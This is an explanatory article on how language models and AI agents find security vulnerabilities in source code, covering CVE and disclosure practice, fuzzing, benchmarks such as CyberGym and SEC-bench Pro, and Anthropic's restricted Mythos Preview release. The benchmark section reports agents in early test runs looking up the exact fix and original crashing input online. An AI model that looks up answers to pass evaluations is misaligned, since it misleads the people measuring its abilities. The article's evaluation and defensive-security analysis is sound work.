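# Language models that find security vulnerabilities in source code: what the demonstrations show and how they are read

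## Software vulnerabilities and the usual ways of finding them

A software vulnerability is a flaw in a program that lets someone do what the program should prevent, such as reading a stranger's messages or taking over a computer remotely. People have searched for vulnerabilities for decades by reading code and using automatic tools. Since 2023, researchers and companies have also used large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which learn from huge amounts of text and can read and write computer code as well as English. Early tests used short snippets of code, but by 2026 the targets included whole operating systems and web browsers. Security specialists disagree about how much difference this makes.

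### Bugs, vulnerabilities and exploits

Programmers write software as source code, text in a language such as C or Python that other software translates into instructions for the processor. Open-source projects publish this text, so anybody can study it, including attackers. Many companies keep their source code private and ship only the translated version, which is much harder to read.

A bug is any mistake that makes a program behave in a way its developers did not intend. If the software in a parcel locker shows the wrong time after the clocks change, that is a bug, but nobody can use it to steal anything. A bug that opens a locker door when someone presses Enter without typing a pickup code is a vulnerability, because it lets a stranger take somebody else's parcel. An exploit is an input or program that takes advantage of a vulnerability, in this case a single press of Enter.

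Exploits are usually much harder to build for real software. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), an analysis by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, treats finding a weakness and building an exploit for it as separate skills, and an attacker needs both.

Many serious vulnerabilities are memory-safety flaws. A running program keeps its data in numbered cells of memory, and in C and C++ the programmer must make sure the program uses only the right ones. If the code reserves room for 64 characters and then copies in 80 without checking that they fit, the last 16 overwrite whatever is stored next to that space (a buffer overflow). In a "use-after-free", the program gives a block of memory back but keeps using it, although other data may occupy it by then. Often the program just crashes, but sometimes an attacker can control which data ends up where, and so read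 secrets or make the computer run the attacker's own instructions. Languages such as Rust and Java prevent most of these mistakes. But Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, a report by the AI company Anthropic on its own model, that operating systems and browsers are written in C and C++, and that even the safer languages have ways to handle memory directly.

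A logic flaw is a mistake in what the code tells the program to do, rather than a stray memory access. OSV's *CURL-CVE-2026-8926* (2026), an entry in a public database of open-source vulnerabilities, describes one in curl, a free tool and code library for transferring data over the internet. When curl searched a file of stored passwords for one user and found no match, it could use the password of another user of the same site. Logic flaws like this are hard to find automatically because nothing crashes, and spotting the mistake requires knowing whose password curl should have used.

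### Names, numbers and ratings

A zero-day is a vulnerability unknown to the software's makers, so no fix exists. A known flaw, or "N-day", can stay dangerous for a long time because a fix protects only the people who install it. *CVE-2026-18924*, a page in the security tracker of the free operating system Debian, lists a use-after-free flaw in curl's library as fixed in Debian's newer releases but still open in two older ones.

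The "CVE" in these names stands for Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. Each entry has a number so that people know they are discussing the same flaw. Software companies, open-source projects and government teams can become numbering authorities, which assign these numbers. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) define a vulnerability as a weakness that someone can exploit to harm the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a product. If the supplier decides that its product has a vulnerability, other authorities should agree. In unclear cases, authorities are to use experience and judgement.

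People sometimes disagree about whether a bug is a vulnerability. The post *a CVE dispute* (2026), on the blog of curl's lead developer Daniel Stenberg, describes one such case. A function in curl wrongly accepted a website's security certificate for a certain malformed address. The project fixed the mistake in December 2025 but refused to give it a CVE number, because an attack would have required a series of unlikely conditions. The reporter appealed to MITRE, the American non-profit that serves as the CVE catalogue's secretariat, and in June 2026 MITRE agreed with curl that the bug was not a vulnerability. The project had reason to issue CVEs sparingly, because curl has around thirty billion installations, according to the post, and every new CVE creates work for security teams all over the world.

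curl also publishes a list of problems that it does not normally count, among them small memory leaks and most cases in which a malicious server can make curl crash and do nothing worse. Since the CVE Program includes loss of availability among the harms, another project could quite properly give a number to the same kind of crash.

Severity is a rating, from low to critical, of how much harm a vulnerability could allow. It is usually based on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which gives a score of up to 10. NIST, the US standards agency, calls scores from 0.1 to 3.9 low, up to 6.9 medium, up to 8.9 high, and 9.0 or more critical. The curl project rejects such scores as misleading and chooses one of the four ratings after discussion. Ratings of the same vulnerability can differ widely, as they do for the password flaw. curl published it in a batch of eighteen vulnerabilities,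 all rated low or medium. Red Hat, which sells a version of Linux, rates it medium in *Bug 2496760 (CVE-2026-8926)* (2026), while Averlon, a security vendor, rates it critical in *CVE-2026-8926*, with a score of 9.1.

For years NIST added its own score to every entry in its vulnerability database. In April 2026, after submissions had risen 263% between 2020 and 2025, it stopped routinely scoring flaws that the numbering authority had already scored (NIST, 2026).

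### From suspicion to published fix

*From suspicion to published curl CVE* (Stenberg, 2025) described how the curl project handled vulnerability reports at the time. Someone who suspected a vulnerability wrote it up on HackerOne, a website for such reports, where only the reporter and curl's seven-person security team could read it. Three or four reports arrived each week. A maintainer, someone responsible for the project who receives reports and approves fixes, usually answered within the hour. The team then triaged the report, which meant checking whether it was real, judging how serious it was and deciding what to do about it. This took anywhere from hours to several days. The team dismissed most reports and moved some to the public list of ordinary bugs.

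For the small fraction of reports that were confirmed, the team and the reporter agreed on a severity and wrote a first patch. The team added fixes for low and medium flaws to the public code immediately, without mentioning security. It added fixes for high and critical flaws only about 48 hours before a release, to give attackers little time to study them. In about five years, the team had rated only two of about eighty confirmed vulnerabilities above medium. The team reserved a CVE number, wrote an advisory explaining the mistake, and told the makers of open-source operating systems about a week before the release. On release day it published everything, including the original report.

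curl has since changed parts of this. It now asks reporters to submit low and medium flaws in public from the start. It also left HackerOne for the code-hosting site GitHub early in 2026 and returned in March. One complaint in *curl security moves again* (2026) was that GitHub sent the full text of each private report out by email, where it might leak.

A researcher who reports a flaw privately needs some assurance that the software's maker will act on it. Researchers customarily set a deadline of 90 days, though the CVE Program does not prescribe one. Under the well-known *90+30 policy* of Project Zero, Google's team of vulnerability researchers, a company had 90 days to release a patch, and the team published the details 30 days after the patch so that users had time to update. If the company had no patch by day 90, the team published anyway, unless it granted a grace period of up to two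 weeks. For flaws that attackers were already using, the deadline was seven days.

This custom is changing. On 13 November 2026, Silvanovich (2026) announced in *Policy and Disclosure* that Project Zero would publish flaws 90 days after reporting them, whether or not a patch was out, and would shorten the period to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 in January 2028. Three days later, Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) set a wait of 30 days for high and critical flaws and 45 for the rest, starting with reports made in January 2027. Anthropic and Project Zero, which is owned by Google, both argue that language models make it more likely that somebody else will find the same flaw during the wait. Both Anthropic and Google sell such models. Unlike Anthropic, Project Zero applies one deadline to all flaws, because Silvanovich holds that severity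 affects the harm to users but not whether an attacker will find the flaw.

### The ordinary tools

In a code review, a person reads the source code. The reviewer is usually a colleague checking a change before it goes in, and sometimes a specialist auditing the whole program. A good reviewer knows what the code is for and can catch logic flaws that automated tools would miss. But reading is slow, and reviewers lose concentration. Large programs can have millions of lines, and a flaw may arise from two passages that are each fine alone but that different people wrote years apart.

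Static analysers search code for suspicious patterns without running it, so they can check even code that hardly ever runs. Simple ones flag every use of a function known to be risky. Better ones mark where outside input enters, trace where it can flow, and report any route by which an unchecked value reaches a dangerous operation. No program can work out exactly how every other program will behave (a limit that goes back to Alan Turing's work in the 1930s), so analysers have to approximate. They raise false alarms about routes that can never occur or, if tuned to report less, miss some that can. They also tend to miss flaws that fit none of their built-in patterns.

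A fuzzer runs the program on huge numbers of generated inputs and watches for crashes. Many fuzzers start from a few valid files, alter them at random and record which parts of the code run on each altered file. They keep the files that reach new code and alter those further, so the search goes deeper into the program. By May 2025, Google's *OSS-Fuzz*, a free service for open-source projects, had helped find and fix over 13,000 vulnerabilities and 50,000 bugs, by Google's own count. It runs continuously, and Google (2017) reported that it often caught new mistakes within hours of their being added to the code. Every bug found comes with the input that triggered it, which the maintainer can run again.

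Fuzzing misses bugs that its inputs don't reach or that they trigger without visible effect. Random changes to an input seldom get past a check that requires one exact value. Logic flaws rarely cause crashes, although Google's fuzzing service did catch an arithmetic error in the encryption library OpenSSL. In GitHub's *Bugs that survive the heat of continuous fuzzing*, a researcher who audits popular projects warns that even those fuzzed for years can contain serious vulnerabilities.

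Many memory errors do not crash a program immediately, so developers use a sanitizer, a tool built into a test version of the program that detects illegal memory use as it happens. LLVM's *AddressSanitizer*, the manual for a widely used sanitizer, lists out-of-bounds access and use-after-free among the errors the tool detects. It gives a typical slowdown of a factor of two, which is acceptable in testing but undesirable in a finished product. A sanitizer detects an error only when some input triggers it, so developers pair it with a fuzzer to supply inputs. Sanitizer alarms are reliable, and Carlini and colleagues concentrated on memory flaws partly because they are so easy to verify this way. An alarm proves that the illegal access occurs, but not that an attacker could exploit it.

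Companies also hire outside teams to run penetration tests, in which the team attacks a running system within agreed limits, typically for days or weeks. These tests can find configuration mistakes and combinations of small weaknesses that nobody would notice from the code alone. They are expensive and cover only what the contract specifies, and their results go out of date as the system changes.

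A bug bounty is an open offer of money to anyone who reports a real vulnerability. It attracts people no company could hire, and the sponsor pays only for results. However, sorting the reports takes time whether or not they are any good. curl ended its bounty in January 2026, and TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop* quotes the project's explanation that rewards gave people too strong an incentive to invent problems.

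### Precision and recall

Precision and recall measure how well any of these methods works. Precision is the share of reported flaws that are real, and recall is the share of real flaws that are reported. In a program with 20 vulnerabilities, one tool might produce 50 reports, of which 10 describe different real flaws and 40 are false alarms. Its precision is 10 out of 50, or 20%, and its recall is 10 out of 20, or 50%. A more cautious tool might produce 5 reports, 4 of them real, for a precision of 80% and a recall of 20%. If each report takes an hour to check, the maintainers spend 40 hours on the first tool's false alarms and one hour on the second's, but the second tool misses 16 vulnerabilities, while the first misses 10.

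Precision is easier to measure than recall because someone can check each report. Measuring recall requires knowing how many flaws a program contains, and nobody knows that for a real program. Researchers therefore estimate recall using programs with flaws they already know about or have planted.

### Agents and harnesses

A language model by itself takes in text and gives back text. An AI agent is a model working in a loop. It requests an action, such as opening a file or running a program, receives the result and chooses the next step. Some agents use an open-weight model, which means that anyone can download its parameters (the numbers set during training) and run it. Others use a model that stays on its owner's computers.

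The harness is the software around the model that chooses what code it sees, gives it tools and checks its answers. "Scaffold" often means the same thing, and *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026), from the model-hosting company Hugging Face, says the terms have blurred as the field has grown. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* reserves "evaluation harness" for the separate software that sets the tasks and grades the results, and notes that evaluating an agent means evaluating the model and its harness together. A harness can include the older tools. Carlini and colleagues, for example, used AddressSanitizer to confirm the memory errors their model reported.

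## How models are tested on source code and what the tests measure

Researchers test language models on source code in four main ways. They ask a model whether a piece of code is vulnerable, have it look for planted flaws, have it reproduce a flaw that is already public, or let it search current software for unreported flaws. Most published percentages come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. These percentages are hard to interpret without the rule. For example, in one benchmark described below, the same runs of the same model score 68% or 22%, depending on what counts as success.

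| Kind of test | What the model receives | Who or what judges | What a pass proves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling | A snippet or a single function | A label stored with the code | The answer agrees with the label |
| Planted flaws | A program containing flaws added for the test | The tester's list | The model can find flaws of the planted sort |
| Reproduction | An old version of a real program, usually with hints | The program itself, run before and after the fix | The model can trigger that known flaw |
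| Open search | Current software | A sanitizer or similar check, then people | The software has a real flaw that was still unfixed |

### Labelling snippets

In the oldest kind of test, a model reads one function and answers "vulnerable" or "safe". Grading is instant because every function comes with a label, but many of the labels are wrong. Large collections such as Devign (2019) and BigVul (2020) took their labels from security fixes, counting the old version of any function changed in a fix as vulnerable. But developers often change several functions in one fix, and some of those were not vulnerable. *The Data Problem in Software Vulnerability Analysis* (Nong, Du and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such collections, reports label accuracy below 60% in widely used ones. It also cites a finding that up to 68% of the pairs of training and test examples were near-duplicates, so a detector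 could do well by memorizing its training data. Detectors trained on this data lost more than half their accuracy on real-world code.

PrimeVul, released in 2024, was the best-known attempt to fix the problems in earlier collections. *VulnGym* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that PrimeVul's makers improved the labelling and removed exact duplicates. PrimeVul also includes 5,480 pairs of a vulnerable function and its fixed version, so a model that calls everything vulnerable gets the fixed version wrong in every pair.

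Even with better labels, a single function may not contain enough code to show whether it is vulnerable. For example, whether a function that copies data without checking its length is dangerous depends on whether its callers check. Nong and colleagues cite a large benchmark in which about one CVE in six has a label that nobody could reliably work out from the code supplied.

A model's precision, the share of its reports that are correct, also depends on how many of the tested functions are vulnerable. In *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?*, Dahiya, Nehra and colleagues (2026) gave six leading models 150 functions, about half of them vulnerable. Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught 92% of the vulnerable functions but also flagged 43% of the safe ones, for a precision of about 70%. In a program with 10,000 functions, 100 of them vulnerable, the same rates would produce 92 correct reports and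 more than 4,200 false ones, a precision of about 2%. SuperIntel, the company behind the study, builds its own security models, and one of them came first, but the arithmetic applies to any test with an artificially even mix of safe and vulnerable functions.

### Planted flaws

Planted flaws let testers calculate recall, and if the testers keep their list of flaws private, no model can have been trained on the answers. Older test suites consist of small programs, each written to contain a known type of weakness. For its AI Cyber Challenge, DARPA, the US military's research agency, instead planted flaws in real open-source projects.

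The weakness of this method is that planted flaws are easier to find than the ones that survive in real software. Nong and colleagues cite evidence that detectors find artificial vulnerabilities more easily than real ones, and that the ranking of detectors can reverse from one suite to another. Real flaws often require several conditions to hold at once in distant parts of the code, and Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026) argue in *SWE-Test* that planted ones rarely do. A real program with planted flaws probably also has some of its own, and a correct report of one of those counts as an error unless somebody checks it.

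### CyberGym

The best-known reproduction test, *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025), comes from the University of California, Berkeley. It contains 1,507 historical vulnerabilities from 188 open-source projects. All came from the records of OSS-Fuzz, Google's fuzzing service, so each had a crashing input and a fix. For each task, an agent receives a short description of the flaw and the source code from just before the fix, typically over a thousand files. The agent must write an input that crashes the program. It can try inputs on a working copy of the program and revise them as often as its budget allows.

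A script then runs the final input on two versions of the program, both built with sanitizers. The input must crash the old version but not the fixed one. If it crashes both, the agent has probably hit some other flaw and scores nothing. This rule makes grading automatic and hard to cheat, since a well-written but mistaken report earns no credit.

The description contains much of what the agent would otherwise have to discover. The researchers used a language model to write it from the developer's note on the fix, and excluded tasks where the note did not give a rough location and cause of the flaw. In one task, the description identified the faulty function in an image-processing program and the condition that triggered the crash. The agent still needed skill to build an image file that met the condition, but it didn't have to find the flaw.

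Wang and colleagues measured how much such hints help. An agent running GPT-4.1 reproduced about 9% of the flaws with the description and 3.5% without it. It did much better when given the crash location as well as the description, and better still with the fix itself. The 3.5% figure understates how often the agent found flaws, because it gets no credit for finding a different one. Across all the experiments, 759 inputs crashed the fixed version, which CyberGym's rule counts as a failure. Thirty-five of them also crashed the newest version of the program, and the researchers traced these to nine previously unreported vulnerabilities.

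*CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, gives the agent no description of the flaw, only the code and a working build of it. The agent has to find a flaw, trigger it and fix it. The benchmark has 920 flaws from 139 projects. GPT-5.4 made the program crash in 68% of tasks, and in 66% it also wrote a fix that stopped that crash and passed the project's tests. The fix also stopped the crash the testers had in mind in only 22% of tasks. The researchers count the 66% as successes, which is reasonable because an agent that finds and fixes a different flaw has still found one. But only the 22% figure gives any information about recall, and it covers just one known flaw per program.

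ZeroDayBench, published by Lau and colleagues in 2026, is also smaller and less open-ended than its name and its subtitle's phrase "unseen zero-day vulnerabilities" suggest. Dahiya and colleagues describe it as a test of patching on 22 CVEs, and Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SEC-bench Pro*, class it with the benchmarks assembled by hand from real vulnerabilities. Each of the 22 flaws accounts for about 4.5 percentage points of the score. Patching a flaw is also a different skill from finding one. In CyberGym-E2E, agents that received the crashing input and the crash report fixed over 80% of the flaws, far more than when they had to find the flaws first.

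### SEC-bench Pro and its three versions

SEC-bench Pro covers larger and harder targets. Lee and colleagues at the University of Illinois collected 344 already fixed vulnerabilities from the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, and from V8 and SpiderMonkey, the parts of Chrome and Firefox that run the code in web pages. The agent is given the source files to examine, the type of flaw and the kind of error to expect, but not a description of the flaw or its exact location. It has 90 minutes and may not use a fuzzer. This is closer to discovery than CyberGym's main task, though a real searcher would not know that a given file contained a particular type of flaw.

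The grader runs each input on the vulnerable version, the version with the fix, and the latest version, which includes all later fixes. A language model then reads the three outputs and decides whether the crash came from the target flaw. Lee and colleagues added the third version because a fix can be incomplete or can leave a closely related flaw that developers repair later. In either case, a correct input may also crash the fixed version, and a two-version test would reject it.

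They also graded the same runs with simpler rules and checked the results by hand. GPT-5.5, the strongest model they tested, solved the following number of tasks.

| Target | Tasks | Any crash on the vulnerable version | Vulnerable version crashes, fixed version runs cleanly | Three versions and model judge | After human check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V8 | 103 | 58 | 18 | 49 | 49 |
| SpiderMonkey | 104 | 68 | 40 | 46 | 46 |
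| Linux kernel | 137 | 116 | 52 | 102 | 106 |

Overall, GPT-5.5 scores 70% under the simplest rule, 32% under the two-version rule, and 58% under the human check. Lee and colleagues present the two-version rule as the one CyberGym uses, but their version is stricter because it requires the fixed program to finish normally, whereas CyberGym requires only that no sanitizer raises an alarm. CyberGym may therefore reject fewer correct answers than this comparison suggests.

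An input that crashes the latest version has probably triggered a different flaw, because developers have already fixed the old one. Lee and colleagues investigated such crashes and found two vulnerabilities in V8 that nobody had reported. Google paid $20,000 for one of them. They also found a real vulnerability in SpiderMonkey, but someone else had already reported it.

### Searching current software

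An open search has no list of known flaws to check results against. The Berkeley team ran one alongside CyberGym, giving agents the latest versions of 431 projects and no description of any flaw. GPT-5 produced 56 crashes. After checking causes and removing duplicates, the researchers counted 22 separate zero-days. GPT-4.1 produced 16 crashes and 7 zero-days, four of which GPT-5 also found.

Anthropic, which sells the models it tests, uses a similar approach on a larger scale, which Carlini and colleagues describe in general terms. Many copies of an agent work in parallel without internet access, each with the source code and a running copy of the program. They start from different parts of the program so that they don't all find the same flaw. Each agent reads code, identifies a possible flaw, and runs the program to test for it. It then reports either that it found nothing or that it found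 a flaw, with an input that demonstrates it. Another copy of the model reviews the report and discards flaws that are trivial or not real. For the most serious flaws, human specialists check the report before it goes to the maintainers.

Carlini and colleagues prefer testing models on zero-days to using benchmarks, partly because a model may remember the answers to a benchmark. The public text that models train on includes security advisories, fixes and articles about famous flaws. When Anthropic asked Claude Mythos Preview to write exploits for known Linux flaws, the model in a few cases referred to published walkthroughs. No description of a true zero-day existed when the model trained, so a model that finds one cannot be recalling it from published text.

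The argument covers only the particular flaw. A model may have read about hundreds of similar mistakes in other programs, as human specialists have, and recognised the pattern. The argument also depends on the flaw being new. Somebody may have already described it on a mailing list or reported it as an ordinary bug without the maker's security team knowing. The SpiderMonkey duplicate shows that finding a flaw does not establish that nobody knew about it.

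An open search can't measure recall, so when it finds nothing, the software may be sound or the model may be weak. Open searches can be used to compare two models only if both models search the same version of the same software with the same budget.

### Budgets, attempts and judges

Raising the budget can improve a score as much as using a newer model. The main runs in CyberGym-E2E had a limit of $10 and 90 minutes per task. Under that limit, Claude Opus 4.6 caused a crash in 40% of tasks. Without the cost limit it reached 66%, close to GPT-5.4's capped score. The older Opus 4.5 found and fixed a flaw in 2% of tasks with a limit of $2 per task, 19% with a limit of $10, and 34% with no cost limit. More than half of its runs had hit the $10 limit, so the capped score partly reflects Anthropic's prices. Time limits have a similar effect. In SEC-bench Pro, Opus 4.6 solved 22% of all the V8 tasks,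 but 61% of those it finished within 90 minutes. The 61% overstates its ability, because the tasks it finished were probably the easier ones.

Repeated attempts matter even more in open searches. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of finding a particular flaw, ten attempts would find it about 10% of the time, a hundred about 63%, and a thousand almost always (the formula is 1 − 0.99ⁿ for n attempts). Anthropic's search of the operating system OpenBSD took a thousand runs, cost just under $20,000, and produced several dozen findings. The run that found the most serious flaw cost less than $50, but as Carlini and colleagues say, that figure makes sense only in hindsight, because nobody knew in advance which run would succeed. Real attempts also aren't independent. In CyberGym-E2E, agents that failed a task usually failed it again, making similar mistakes. A second try with feedback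 on the first raised Opus 4.5's success rate only from 34% to 41%.

Results also depend on what counts as a correct answer. VulnGym, from a team led by researchers at the Chinese company Tencent, gives an agent a generous hint, the published title and description of a flaw. The agent must then identify both where an attacker's input enters the program and where the damage happens, each to within five lines. An agent that understood the flaw but named a different entry point would fail. On the hardest tasks, the best of nine combinations of model and harness succeeded for 7 of 31 advisories, or 23%.

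*ChainVul* (2026) sorts existing benchmarks by whether they compare the location of the flaw, its category, or the reasoning. Each type has a drawback. For example, a model can name the right category for the wrong reason, and a judge that accepts only one line of reasoning will reject sound alternatives. In the *VulContextBench* (2026) tests, agents usually opened the relevant code while exploring but often left it out of the evidence they finally reported, which can also lose them credit.

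Many benchmarks rely on crashes because a crash usually settles whether a reported flaw is real. But crashes mainly reveal memory errors. A person or another model has to judge logic flaws, such as the one in curl's password handling. In SEC-bench Pro, the model judge matched human judgments with 99% precision and 97% recall, but it had crash reports to work from. *Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth* (2026) tested models on 40 code changes that had introduced real flaws. The flaws were known from bug bounties, penetration tests and a company's own engineers, so they were more varied than fuzzer crashes. However, the judge was GPT-5.5, which was also one of the models tested, and nobody measured whether it favoured its own answers. The results came from single runs, and each flaw accounted for 2.5 percentage points of a model's score.

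*On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) changed only the test settings, not the model, and got different scores. It proposes that every published result state the exact instructions, the tools and network access the agent had, and where the source code came from.

### Remembered and looked-up answers

The usual test for memorization compares a model's results on flaws published before its training data ends with its results on flaws published afterwards. A model that mostly recalls answers should do worse on the later flaws. In CyberGym, Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced 11.9% of the earlier flaws and 12.5% of the later ones, while GPT-4.1 reproduced 9.7% and 5.6%. None of the differences was statistically significant, and both Berkeley teams conclude that memorization has little effect.

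The evidence is weaker for some models. GPT-4.1 reproduced eight of the 142 flaws in its later group, too few to detect a moderate effect. In CyberGym-E2E, GPT-5.2's success rate fell from 21.7% to 13.0%, which could also be chance. Still, the results make it unlikely that memory accounts for most of the successes, and writing a crashing input takes more than recalling that a flaw exists. Memory is a bigger worry when the model only has to give a verdict, because it could then answer correctly without reading the code, as *VulContextBench* points out.

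Testing only on recent flaws helps keep models from relying on memorized answers, but only until the next model comes out with newer training data. SWE-Test instead ran a fuzzer on real programs, selected hard-to-reach points in the code that the fuzzer had eventually reached, and asked agents to write inputs that reach the same points. Nobody has published such inputs, so models can't have memorized them. The best of 15 combinations of model and harness reached 55% of the targets when given feedback on how close it was getting. The test covers only one part of finding a vulnerability, which is reaching a given point in the code.

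Agents with internet access can also look up the answers. Lee and colleagues found that in early runs of SEC-bench Pro, agents had opened the exact fix for one Linux flaw and downloaded the original crashing input for another. GPT-5.5 solved 122 of the 137 Linux tasks in those runs, compared with 106 in the final runs, which were offline. Some of the drop occurred because the early runs also let agents act as the machine's administrator, which made many flaws easier to trigger than they would be for an ordinary user.

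### Saturated tests and the missing discovery benchmark

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer show which is better. The maximum may be below 100% because some tasks are faulty. Epoch AI estimates that about 5% of CyberGym's descriptions are too vague to identify the flaw. In 2025 the best models had solved about a fifth of CyberGym, and Epoch AI now considers it essentially saturated. Carlini and colleagues wrote in April 2026 that Mythos Preview "mostly saturates" the benchmarks Anthropic had been using. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) quotes a warning from Stanford's AI Index that "evaluations intended to be challenging for years are saturated in months."

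In June 2026, Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence on Mythos and concluded that no unsaturated benchmark measured how well models find vulnerabilities in source code, though it found several for building exploits. The closest to such a benchmark was an Anthropic test in which models look for crashes in OSS-Fuzz projects. Mythos 5 caused a crash 80% of the time, Mythos Preview 77% and Claude Opus 4.8 62%. Anthropic keeps the test private, so outsiders can't run it or inspect its tasks.

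The gap has since narrowed. CyberGym-E2E, which appeared the same month, already left room for higher scores, at least by its stricter measure. *FuzzingBrain-Bench V1*, an August benchmark by Sheng, Kezic and Chen (2026), is the closest match to what Epoch AI was looking for. An agent receives an open-source project with no description and earns points for any distinct crash it causes, up to a limit for each of 77 challenges. The best of three models, Claude Opus 4.8, caused crashes in 60 challenges but earned only 196 of 579 points. Mythos 5 would probably do better, going by Anthropic's private test. Some of the crashes that earn points may share a cause or be useless to an attacker.

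*Vulnerability Localization Benchmark* (Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues, 2026) covers a wider range of flaws. The team, mostly at the network equipment and security company Cisco, took 500 real vulnerabilities from 290 projects in languages such as Go, Java and Python. An agent is told only the general type of weakness and has to name the files that developers later changed to fix it. The score combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1. GPT-5.5 scored highest, at 0.229. In 38% of the tasks, no model named a correct file. When GPT-5.5 searched the fixed versions at its highest effort, it still reported vulnerable files in 72% of them.

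These low scores reflect the rules as well as the models. Agents had only 15 commands to search a whole project and could not run the program to check a suspected flaw, as Anthropic's agents routinely do. Reporting a real flaw in a file that the developers did not change counted as an error, as did reporting any flaw in a fixed version, even though some of those versions surely contain other flaws. The test is public and leaves models much room to improve, but it measures how well a model can guess where to look after a brief read. *Introducing dfbench v1* (2026), which presents the security company depthfirst's own benchmark, lists the discovery of zero-days and precision over a whole open-ended audit as two things that CyberGym leaves out. A public test of both would need people to check every report the models make, including those that match no known flaw.

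## The case for alarm

People who find these results alarming tend to argue from five premises. Language models now find flaws that experts and automatic tools missed for decades. They do it cheaply, with many copies searching at once. The skill came from models getting better at coding in general, so every leading AI company's models will gain it. People without security training can use it. And defenders have to fix every flaw, because attackers need only one. If these premises are right, criminals and hostile states could soon break into far more systems than they can today, at least until defenders catch up.

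Nearly the whole argument for alarm appears in what Anthropic published on 7 April 2026, when it announced Claude Mythos Preview and declined to release it to the public.

### What Anthropic claimed, showed and withheld

Carlini and colleagues wrote that Mythos Preview could find and exploit zero-days in every major operating system and every major web browser when a user told it to. In a companion announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic reported that the model had found thousands of high-severity vulnerabilities, and wrote that AI models could now surpass "all but the most skilled humans" at this work. The vulnerability count covers all the software searched and rests mostly on the model's own ratings, since human contractors had reviewed only 198 reports by then.

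The oldest published example was in OpenBSD, a free operating system known for its security and often used in firewalls. When data arrives over the internet with gaps in it, the receiving computer tells the sender which parts it has. OpenBSD did not check these messages properly, so an attacker could crash the machine remotely by sending one with impossible numbers.

The software developer Simon Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, checked part of this himself. He found the fix in OpenBSD's public records, dated 25 March, and saw that it added a check to code that was 27 years old. OpenBSD had listed it as a "reliability fix", and the flaw does let an attacker crash a machine rather than take it over. It was still the most serious flaw found in a thousand runs on OpenBSD, which speaks well of the system.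 The flaw's age alarms people because specialists had been reading this code for security mistakes since the 1990s.

The flaw in FFmpeg, a free library that many services use to process video, had been there for 16 years. According to Anthropic, automated tests had run the faulty line five million times without catching the problem. The flaw matters only when a file splits a single frame into an enormous number of pieces, which normal video does not do. Carlini and colleagues do not consider it critical and expect it to be hard to exploit. They also described a flaw in a type of program that cloud companies use to isolate customers from one another, but did not name the program because its makers had not yet fixed the flaw.

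Anthropic kept most of the evidence private for the same reason. Over 99% of the vulnerabilities were still unpatched in April, and publishing them would have helped attackers. For some of them, Anthropic published a hash, a short fingerprint computed from a document. Once a flaw is fixed, Anthropic can release the document, and anyone can recompute the hash to confirm that the company had the document in April. Anthropic promised to release each document within 135 days of reporting the flaw. The hash can't show how good the document is, though, and Carlini and colleagues concede that the documents could even be empty.

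Anthropic also left out the failures. The security specialist Bruce Schneier and David Lie complained in *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026) that the public had seen "a highlight reel of spectacular successes" and could not tell how often the model flagged sound code as vulnerable. Protecting unpatched software does not explain this omission, because an overall false-alarm rate would not help an attacker. Anthropic did publish more validation figures in May.

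### Project Glasswing

Anthropic gave the model to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It called the programme Project Glasswing and committed up to $100 million in usage credits, along with $4 million in donations to open-source security groups.

Anthropic limited access to the model for two reasons. It expected similar models to spread before long, possibly to people with no interest in using them safely, and wanted the makers of the most important software to find and fix its flaws first. It also had no reliable way to stop ordinary users from using the model to commit crimes. In a May update on *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic wrote that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse.

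The limit also benefited Anthropic commercially. Partners pay for the model once they have used up their credits, and Willison remarked that calling a model too dangerous to release "is a great way to build buzz". He still expected the caution to prove justified, and thought it reasonable to make the general public wait so that trusted teams could have a head start.

Schneier and Lie also thought Anthropic was trying to act responsibly, but they objected that a private company was deciding alone which critical systems to defend first, when the people who depend on a hospital or a power grid would bear the consequences of anything it missed. They doubted that fifty companies could cover enough of the software at risk. Language models do best on software that resembles their training data, such as popular open-source projects, and worse on medical devices, industrial controls and the systems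 of regional banks. An attacker who knows one of those fields could supply the knowledge a model lacks, but Anthropic's own engineers could not. In June, Anthropic announced in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that it was admitting about 150 more organisations, including some in power, water and healthcare.

The original arrangement lasted about six months. By mid-June Anthropic had two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The US government restricted access to both on security grounds. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic restored worldwide access to Fable 5 two weeks later, after the government relaxed its controls. Over the summer, Anthropic described its plans for wider access in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*. In October it moved the Glasswing members into a larger programme, where security professionals apply for one of three levels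 of access.

### The price of a search

The search of OpenBSD cost just under $20,000, an average of about $20 per run and a few hundred dollars per finding, including minor ones. Several hundred runs on FFmpeg cost about $10,000 and found several important vulnerabilities besides the 16-year-old one.

Carlini and colleagues warn that the $50 run that found the old OpenBSD flaw looks like a bargain only in hindsight. Anyone hoping to find such a flaw must be ready to pay for the whole search, and may still find nothing. The totals also appear to cover only the use of the model, not the wages of the people who set up the search and checked the results.

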